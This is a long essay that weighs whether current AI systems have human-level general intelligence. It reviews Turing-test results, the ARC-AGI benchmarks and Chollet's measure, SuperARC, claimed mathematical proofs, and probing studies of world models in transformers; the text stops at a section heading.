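In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, four researchers in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science argue that it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, they look for breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains.

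They judge general intelligence by the standard of an individual person. People make mistakes and none has mastered every field, so a system can be generally intelligent without being perfect or universal. It also does not have to work like a human brain or outdo humans. An earlier Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, made a similar point with ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was already general-purpose even though today's computers are far faster and more reliable.

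Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly the standard of the Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields and competent creative work. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They think that frontier models had reached the first two tiers by early 2026, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

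The step from this evidence to the conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. We can't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. If a colleague solves a physics problem, explains a joke and plans a good trip, the best explanation is that she is intelligent. Luck or an answer found online might explain one success, but these explanations become less plausible as the successes accumulate. Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

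The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, accepts this kind of inference but thinks it fails for language models. He argues that we should use everything we know, including that these systems were built by engineers and did not grow up or go to school. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if many people have been making imitation apples. He also describes a look-up table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation, which could pass any test conducted by keyboard but which nobody would call intelligent.

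That table would have to be very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin says the size is beside the point, because the table only has to show that good outputs can come from something unintelligent. It does show this, but size matters when we judge an actual model. A network that fits in a data centre can't store a reply for every conversation, so it must produce most of its replies from something more compact. The question is how far that something extends beyond the examples it came from.

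Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, some more convincingly than others. One objection is that models have no goals of their own and act only when asked. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers correctly whenever consulted, would still be intelligent. They answer the claim that intelligence needs a body by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that they call the demand for a body biased towards humans, yet base their own definition on what humans can do, which includes controlling a body. They could avoid this tension by stating that they leave out motor tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises a related slip, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

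Their answer to the objection about false statements is that people also confidently assert false memories. That is true, but a commenter pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers are likely to be weak, while it is much harder to predict where a language model will go wrong.

The objection most relevant to stored skill is that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is just as good as one who took one year. The two are equally good at chess, but many people would say that the faster learner is more intelligent, and we would expect the faster learner to be ahead after a week of playing a newly invented game.

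### What the Turing test measured

The best-known evidence for the first tier is Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that an interrogator should exchange messages with a human and a machine at the same time and try to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online platform and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person. They picked ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

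This was the first solid evidence that a machine could pass Turing's original version of the test. But GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games when it was told only to convince the interrogator that it was human. It passed when it was told to act as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. This persona roughly doubled its win rate without making the model more intelligent, so most of the difference must have come from style.

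The interrogators' methods support this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly explained their verdicts by citing the witness's language and the flow of the conversation. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when a witness lacked knowledge that any AI would have, so the machine had to hide some of its abilities to do well.

Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of substitutability, or whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. Substitutability matters for fraud and for some jobs. But passing the test is weaker evidence of intelligence than the achievements in the second tier, and Chen and colleagues' case would be almost as strong without it.

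### The reply from Marcus and colleagues

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and then a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that doing well on benchmarks, even many of them, is not enough for general intelligence. A benchmark tests a narrow ability under controlled conditions, and developers have an incentive to train models on the benchmark itself or on very similar data. Marcus and his co-authors mention medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing but became unstable when the data changed slightly. A model that answers correctly without the key information can't have needed it, so it was probably relying on some other pattern in the test.

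Quattrociocchi and colleagues also warn against reasoning from behaviour to the process behind it. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, including photographs they hadn't seen before, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't think this means that pigeons can reason flexibly. In a more recent comparison, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdict, but when there was little evidence, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

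These examples are good evidence that matching answers can hide a difference. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and find such modest effects hard to square with general intelligence. But even a brilliant employee adds nothing to productivity if given no work, and AI's effect on the economy likewise depends on how firms use it as well as on what it can do.

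Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI means, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as success across a wide range of environments. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues should reject this definition if behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, as they argue, because its formula adds up the rewards an agent earns regardless of how it earns them.

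A high score by itself proves little about a model's intelligence, because there is often another explanation for it. But that explanation has to account for everything the model can do. Training on a test can explain a high score on that test, and leaked questions can explain high scores on a few others, but neither can explain how a model solved a problem to which nobody had the answer.

### What counts as a new problem

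Critics often say that language models can only interpolate, or fill gaps between examples they have already seen, and cannot extrapolate beyond them. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one commenter said there are strong theoretical reasons to believe this, but that most of what humans do is interpolation too. Another replied that the distinction is hard to apply outside toy examples, because almost every new input counts as extrapolation in a space with very many dimensions.

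A calculation shows why. Suppose we measure the height of 100 people. The chance that the next person's height falls between the shortest and the tallest is 99/101, or 98%. If we instead take 500 unrelated measurements of each person, the chance that the next person falls within the earlier range on all of them is (99/101)⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. By this standard almost every new person is unlike anyone measured before, although nobody would find them especially surprising.

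A sentence has many more than 500 features that could differ, so we learn very little from the fact that a model's input was literally new. To distinguish intelligence from stored skill, a problem has to be new in a way that makes the old methods fail, or at least makes it hard to see which one to use.

### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill at a task doesn't measure intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. The resulting system may be helpless when the rules change, as Deep Blue would have been. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the process of acquiring skills and treats skill as only the product of that process.

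His measure is skill-acquisition efficiency. Leaving aside the weights that make some tasks and skill levels count for more, a system's score for learning one task is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

All three quantities are shares of the information in a solution to the task. *Prior knowledge* is the share the system had before it started, and *experience* is the share it picked up while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share that the simplest solution to the training examples leaves out. If the examples cover nearly everything that will come up, this share is close to zero. Chollet averages the scores over a range of tasks, so doing well at only one doesn't help much.

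Suppose two systems reach the same level at a new game, and both begin with 20% of what they need. The first plays a few rounds, which supply another 10%. The simplest strategy that succeeds in those rounds leaves out 60% of a full solution, so the system's score is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1) = 2. The second plays thousands of rounds, which supply 60% of the solution and leave only 10% to work out beyond the examples. Its score is 0.1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.125, one sixteenth of the first system's, even though they play equally well.

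Much of what a language model knows comes from its training data. Whether we call this prior knowledge or experience, it goes in the denominator of Chollet's measure of intelligence if it is relevant to the task. This is why a model can pass a law exam without Chollet considering it intelligent.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that the broad everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. That seems right. A retired judge who no longer learns quickly can still reason well about a difficult case, and few people would say her intelligence consists only of how fast she can learn something new.

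### The ARC puzzles

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real task, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and no general method can find that length. He therefore designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules rely only on basic notions that nearly all people have, such as objects and symmetry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't succeed by remembering the answer to another puzzle.

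In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet said that language models' scores on the puzzles rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Later that year OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that GPT models never had before. Models have since done almost as well on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025.

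Much of this may not have been adaptation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that Chollet co-founded, explains how a developer can train skill into a model even on puzzles designed to prevent this. The model can write new puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions and train on its own successful reasoning, millions of times over. The private test puzzles would then closely resemble ones it had practised. The foundation believes this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 received grids of plain numbers with no mention of ARC, but its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers.

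*PotARCin* (2026) also questions whether a model that produces the right grid has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related tasks. A person who understands a rule can normally also recognise a grid that breaks it.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few possible actions, but no instructions, and has to find out how the game works and even what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level is

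(human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 1.

On ARC-AGI-3, if a person needs 10 actions to solve a game, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Trying everything therefore earns almost nothing. People could solve every game, but all frontier models scored below 1% at launch. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

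The table, from ARC Prize's *Results*, shows what happened next.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
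| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the grid puzzles but nearly 70 points apart on the games. Skill at the older puzzles therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can learn an unfamiliar game, as one would expect if some models had mainly practised the puzzles.

The top scores on the games are harder to attribute to stored skill. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, and it reports that it was wrong.

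These scores depend partly on the software around the model. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% when it can carry its private reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3% in a standard set-up where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard set-up with 81.2%. The extra software only helps the model remember what it has already thought and contains no advice about the games, so the gap between Astra's two scores matters less than it may seem to. By contrast, people supplied most of the intelligence when Claude Opus 4.6 used software written by hand for a particular game. With that software, it scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder.

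Counting actions also leaves out some of what Chollet's formula includes. Thinking isn't counted, so a model can consider thousands of moves before making one. Training isn't counted either, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on a great many other games. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses in one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. A commenter on Leiter Reports compared such contests to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight because it goes as fast as a bird. The comparison is fair for energy but misleading for experience, because Astra learned from less experience within each game than people did.

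*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. One result from this year's competition supports the objection for ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a tiny network, with 76 million parameters and no earlier training, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score of 24%. The network can do nothing except solve these puzzles. The objection applies less to the games, which differ much more from one another, although they all have fixed rules and a definite goal.

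### Zenil's test

A team led by Hector Zenil of King's College London, whom Nautilus interviewed in *Looking for signs of intelligence in chatbots*, published another test, SuperARC, in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. SuperARC ties intelligence to compression. A system has to find a short description that generates the data it is shown, which it can then use to predict what comes next. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* reports a mathematical proof that compressing well and predicting well are equivalent.

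The digits of π illustrate what the team is looking for. Each digit occurs about equally often, so counting them hardly helps anyone guess the next one, and ordinary file compression hardly shortens the list. But a program of a few lines can compute as many digits as we like. Someone who finds that program has discovered the rule behind the data, which counting digits alone doesn't reveal.

The team compared language models, including versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, with a system that combines neural networks and symbolic rules. The team found that the models were far from general intelligence and often stuck around the same level. Newer versions brought small and fragile improvements.

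These results count against the claim that language models reliably find the rule behind what they see. They are also old for this field, since the journal received the paper in June 2025, more than a year before GPT-6. It isn't clear that the test measures general intelligence. A program built only to search for short programs could do well on it and be useless for anything else, and most people would do badly with the digits of π if they knew nothing about circles.

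### Problems nobody had solved

Somebody already knows the answers to test questions, so there is always some chance that a model has seen them or something very similar. Open problems in mathematics don't have this weakness. The first successes on such problems were proofs of a few conjectures from a long list by Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the models searched through and recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open only because few people had tried them.

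In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Zvi in *AI #196*, the proof was originally 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture for generations, so it had not stayed open through neglect, and no model could have memorised the proof.

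Someone could still argue that recombining known techniques is stored skill, but that argument would also apply to nearly all of mathematics. Most human proofs combine known techniques too, and the hard part is finding a combination that works among an astronomical number that don't.

A better reason for caution is that Alpöge worked on the proof too, so it doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. Another is that mathematics is unusual in letting a computer check whether a step is valid, so a model can try a very large number of ideas and reliably rule out those that fail. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize organisers see the Riemann proof and OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids as signs that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally.

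### Research tasks

Most research has nothing like Lean to check whether an idea is right, and researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March the company's agents could complete, without help, 23% of research tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, and that by October they could complete 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). A long task isn't necessarily a new kind of task, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the failures came from unfamiliar problems.

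Memorised answers can't explain the Riemann proof or the games that a model learns faster than people do. But in both cases the system could find out whether an idea had worked. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in April that reasoning models can automate work where they know the field well and get exact feedback on their answers, and that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way. Mathematics meets both conditions. The games give feedback, but the models didn't know the rules, so Astra's results suggest that knowing the field now matters less, unless Astra's training included many similar games. Neither success is much evidence of how models would do on problems where nobody can quickly check an answer.

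### Do the critics keep moving the bar?

Many defenders of AI think no achievement would ever satisfy the critics. The writer Pamela McCorduck called this the "AI effect". She wrote that whenever a computer learned to play good draughts or solve an informal problem, a chorus of critics said, "that's not thinking".

Chollet thinks the complaint that critics have changed their standard for intelligence rests on a mistake about what the earlier tests showed. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have had a general ability to learn, whereas programmers may have supplied a chess program's skill directly. Critics who changed their minds about chess may therefore not have changed their standard, but may have realised that chess had never been a good test.

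This defence is convincing only if the critic says in advance what would count as success. Chollet has done this better than most. He rejected the Turing test in 2019, years before GPT-4.5 passed it, because it relies on unreliable human judges. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that when models were still scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, he said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Lukas Donkers, one of the game developers, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a perfect score wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but a failing score would mean it had not. When the perfect scores came, ARC Prize kept to both statements. It called the result meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI.

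It is harder to say what Quattrociocchi and colleagues would accept. Some of their criteria are testable, such as carrying on a long task without constant human help, and models have come much closer to meeting that one since they wrote their paper. But it is unclear whether any person has ever produced a "genuinely novel" strategy, if that means one that doesn't recombine anything known.

The ARC Prize foundation plans to release a fourth test in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test invention, with tasks that can't be solved by applying known ideas. This raises the standard again, but it also tests something that games with fixed rules and goals could not.

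## Do language models have an internal model of the world?

A language model could win a game it has never played before by building an internal model of what objects the game contains, where they are now, and what each action does to them. The blog post that compared LLMs to calculators denied that LLMs have such models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds the opposite view, that a network trained to predict text learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world and the people in it. Researchers have been testing this since at least 2022, and their results contradict one another less than they seem to, because the experiments tested for different things.

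### Three senses of "world model"

*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a scale of models that Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed, with the solar system as the example. A look-up table contains memorised answers to a fixed list of questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that, but of the four, only a gravitational simulator can show how Earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5% heavier.

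This scale ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. We also need to know how a neural network uses a model, so it helps to separate three senses of the term.

| Sense | What has to be true | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The network's internal activity contains information about the state of the world | Train a simple probe to read it |
| Middle | The network uses that information to produce its output | Alter the information and see whether the output changes to match |
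| Strong | The information is coherent and carries over to new tasks | Set new tasks that depend on the same states, or look for situations in which the network breaks the rules |

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give exact definitions of the weak and middle senses. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the living room into an image, and a network turns the image into internal activity and then into commands for the motors. The world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network *contains* this model if some simple function of its activity gives the right position:

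φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W)))

Here W is the room, α is the camera, f₁ is the first part of the network, g is the probe, and φ maps the room directly to the position on the plan. The equation requires the camera, network and probe together to give the same position as φ. The network also *uses* the model if one could work out the motor commands from the position on the plan alone.

The function g has to be simple, because a complicated one could find the robot in the image by itself, and its success would reveal little about the network. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which multiply each number in the activity by a fixed weight and add up the results. If the activity is (0.5, 2, 1) and the weights are (2, 1, −1), the probe estimates that the robot is 2 metres from the wall. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add that a world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function can get the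 position directly from the input. Otherwise the network may just have passed on what was already in the data.

On this approach, perfect behaviour isn't enough to show that a program has a world model. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the list of moves in a table, and it would be unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. The definition doesn't require the network to simulate the effects of actions, so a map would count as a model. It also doesn't cover understanding. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even a full world model is not enough for that.

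### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white tiles on an 8-by-8 board. When a player traps some of the opponent's tiles between two of their own, the trapped tiles flip to that player's colour, so a single move can change several squares.

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, also by Mitchell, describes a 2022 experiment in which Kenneth Li and others trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's LLMs, on 20 million simulated games of Othello. Each game was a list of legal moves, such as E3, D3, C5, with no attempt at good play. The researchers gave the network no information about the board, the two players or the tiles changing colour. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

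The researchers then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read from the network's activity whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but more powerful probes, which were small neural networks, got about 98% of squares right. Several prominent AI researchers were impressed. Mitchell was not, because the network's activity might have been a compressed list of the moves, and a powerful enough probe could have worked out the board from that list.

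Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, then found that linear probes do work, with 99.5% accuracy, if they classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". The labels matter because a linear probe has to interpret a number in the model's activity the same way on every turn. If a number is positive whenever a tile belongs to the player who has just moved, it indicates a black tile after Black's move and a white tile after White's. A probe for "black" would therefore be wrong on half the turns, while a probe for "mine" would avoid this error. The result changed Mitchell's mind about the evidence, and she and some collaborators tried to refute it and failed.

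That establishes a world model in the weak sense. To test for the middle sense, Li's team and later Nanda's altered the network activity that encoded the board but left the list of moves unchanged. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, so it was using this information to predict legal moves.

In 2024 student researchers in a training programme that Nanda had set up looked more closely at how the network computes the board. They found a "bag of heuristics", their term for many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. One neuron, for instance, becomes active if someone has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". Individual rules are sometimes wrong and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always produce the right board.

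This finding is compatible with the earlier ones, although it is sometimes treated as a refutation of them. The network's activity still represents the board, and the network still uses that representation. But the finding casts doubt on whether Othello-GPT has a world model in the strong sense. A person who knows how trapping works can play on a 10-by-10 board straight away, whereas a neuron's rule about A4 does not cover squares that the training games never included.

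### Places and dates in Llama-2

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for something similar in Llama-2, a family of LLMs from Meta that, unlike Othello-GPT, was trained on English text. Their 2023 paper, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, reports that the models' activity encodes where places are and when things happened, in a form that linear probes can read. Projecting the activity for place names onto a suitable flat plane produces a rough map of the world.

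This supports the weak sense in a real language model, but it may not satisfy the condition that the network learned the map. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that simple counts of which words appear near which others already contain a rough linear model of geography and much else. Texts that mention Lisbon probably mention Porto more often than Osaka, and with enough such counts one can place cities roughly where they belong. The network may therefore have needed to do very little to get its map. This also counts against the view that text contains only words and nothing about the world, since much of geography can apparently be recovered just by counting.

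### The inductive bias probe

A probe that reads a network's activity can't show what the network would do with a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this based on inductive bias, the kind of pattern a network tends to settle on when several fit the data. A network that has learned how some world works should favour patterns that fit that world.

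Their simplest world is a line of five positions. A sequence of moves starts at position 1, and each move goes left, goes right or stays put. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same *state*. Vafa and colleagues first trained networks to predict the next move in such sequences. The test then goes as follows:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1. Every sequence that ends in the same state gets the same label.
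2. Show the network 100 labelled sequences and train it briefly to predict the labels.
3. Ask it to label sequences that it hasn't seen with labels.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, and compare the answers for pairs of sequences.

The score for *respecting* states measures how often the network gives the same label to two sequences that lead to the same state, as it should. The score for *distinguishing* states measures how often the labels differ when the sequences lead to different states, which should happen often. Both scores run from 0 for uninformative answers to 1 for perfect ones. Neither score is enough by itself, since a network that labelled every sequence "1" would respect states perfectly but never distinguish them.

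The table gives results for a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network. "None" means that the network had not learned to predict moves before the test.

| Network | Earlier training | Line: respects | Line: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | Predicting moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
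| LSTM | None | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | Predicting moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the line of five positions, every trained network predicted a legal move 100% of the time, yet the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating sequences that lead to the same state alike. In Othello, training on 20 million games did not improve the transformer's score for treating games that lead to the same board alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart.

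Vafa and colleagues guessed that the networks were instead tracking the set of legal next moves, which can be the same for two different Othello boards. When the researchers trained networks to write out the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the right one. The transformer also scored 0.46 for distinguishing boards with the same legal moves, against 0.63 for boards with different ones. These results make sense because the training never rewarded the network for telling apart two boards that allow the same moves.

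The scores may make the networks look worse than they are. When Vafa and colleagues trained the same transformer to judge which player had more tiles on the board, it was right 95.6% of the time, while a transformer that had never seen Othello games reached 75.4%. So what it had learned about the game carried over to a new task. Random labels have no connection with anything that happens in Othello, so they may be a harsher test than most tasks people would care about.

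### Planets without gravity

In one experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn Isaac Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler had already found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to tides, falling apples and much else.

They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which follows from the two masses and the distance:

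F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The transformer predicted forces poorly even for our own solar system. To find out what law it was following, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They applied it to five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. For one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). This formula leaves out distance, and its value varies by at most a factor of about two, whatever the mass m₁. Another sample gave sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), where r is the distance. The same method found Newton's law all five times when applied to a very simple learner that was given the true masses and distances.

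The transformer therefore had no Newtonian world model in the strong sense. It could still have had a different one, because the test can only check for a model that somebody has thought of in advance. Kepler also predicted orbits well without knowing about forces.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general LLMs (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet around a sun, with the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the size at the rest. The prompt didn't mention that these numbers were forces. In all five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor.

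These models can state Newton's law, since it is in countless textbooks. The pattern was also simple, because the masses stay the same within one solar system and the missing number therefore depends only on the planet's distance from the sun, which one can calculate from its coordinates. But the models failed to recognise that the law applied to a column of unlabelled numbers. That is a real weakness in the strong sense, although the experiment covered only five solar systems and the models are now more than a year old.

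### Kepler or Newton, depending on the set-up

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the transformer's failure more to how Vafa and colleagues presented the data than to transformers themselves. They identify three problems and a simple remedy for each.

**Neighbouring positions looked unrelated.** Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and made each bin a token. Every token starts with a random vector, so at first the network can't tell that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 12. It has to learn this from the data.

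Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned to represent positions. The best linear probe for a coordinate had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the network can't calculate the distances it needs to work out the force.

In a simpler experiment with waves, the map's error, measured as 1 − R², was proportional to V^1.33 / D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate. One solution is to use fewer bins, but Liu and colleagues preferred to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

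Vafa and colleagues had also tried ordinary numbers and found that they worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that the network feeds each prediction back in as input, so a small error leads to a larger one, and the predicted planet may crash into the sun. They fixed this by adding a little random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs.

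**The network was given too many past positions.** With these two changes the network predicted orbits well, but it still didn't represent forces precisely. Newton's laws need only the last two positions to predict the next one. If a planet's coordinate was 10 and is now 12, without any force it will next be 14. If it is 13.9 instead, the force accounts for the missing 0.1. A network given a hundred past positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues trained networks with both amounts of context and used linear probes to look for the force and the dimensions of the ellipse.

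| Past positions the network sees | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with a long context resembled Kepler's model of orbits, while the one with a short context resembled Newton's. The Keplerian network also made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So rewarding a network only for accurate predictions does not particularly favour a Newtonian model.

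This is a good explanation of why the original network represented space so poorly. It is a weaker reply to the claim that transformers don't learn models they can apply elsewhere. Linear probes are evidence for a world model in the weak sense, and Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the test in which the network has to learn a new task from a few examples. Their set-up was also easier because every planet orbited a sun of the same mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the mass. Two positions are not enough to determine an unknown mass, so shortening the context would probably not work there without further changes.

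### Chess against an opponent who wants illegal moves

Othello-GPT nearly always predicts a legal move in an ordinary game, but a network with a coherent model of the rules should do so in any game. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested this for chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, varying the training games and the training method. They call a network *sound* if it produces a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. Nobody can check every sequence, so they built opponents that play legal moves and try to provoke an illegal reply. The most effective opponent plays the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal move.

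None of the 24 networks was sound. The best opponent made one network, trained on 10 million random games, play an illegal move in 97% of games. Yet in ordinary tests, the networks trained on the largest datasets predicted legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

A network trained on 16 million games between people had a much lower failure rate, just under 40%, but the rate rose to 86% when games began with 30 random moves by each player. The network had seemed robust partly because its moves steered games towards the kinds of position that occur in human play. Many of the networks also became very unreliable once a game lasted longer than any in their training data, although the rules of chess don't change as a game goes on.

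The networks see only a list of moves, so they are in effect playing blindfold, and a person playing blindfold against an opponent trying to confuse them would probably make some illegal moves too. But losing track of the board is a weaker explanation for the illegal moves of networks trained on the largest collections. When Balogh and Jelasity probed these networks, the board that the probe read was usually accurate enough to rule out the illegal move that the network played anyway. In one experiment, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves would have been legal on that board.

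Unlike Othello-GPT, most of these networks thus seem to have a world model in the weak sense but not in the middle sense. The contrast may be less sharp, because the chess probes read only the last layer, and an earlier layer could have used information about the board in a form the probes missed. Finding information about the board in a network's activity also does not guarantee that the network relies on it.

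### Simulating a kitchen and a web shop

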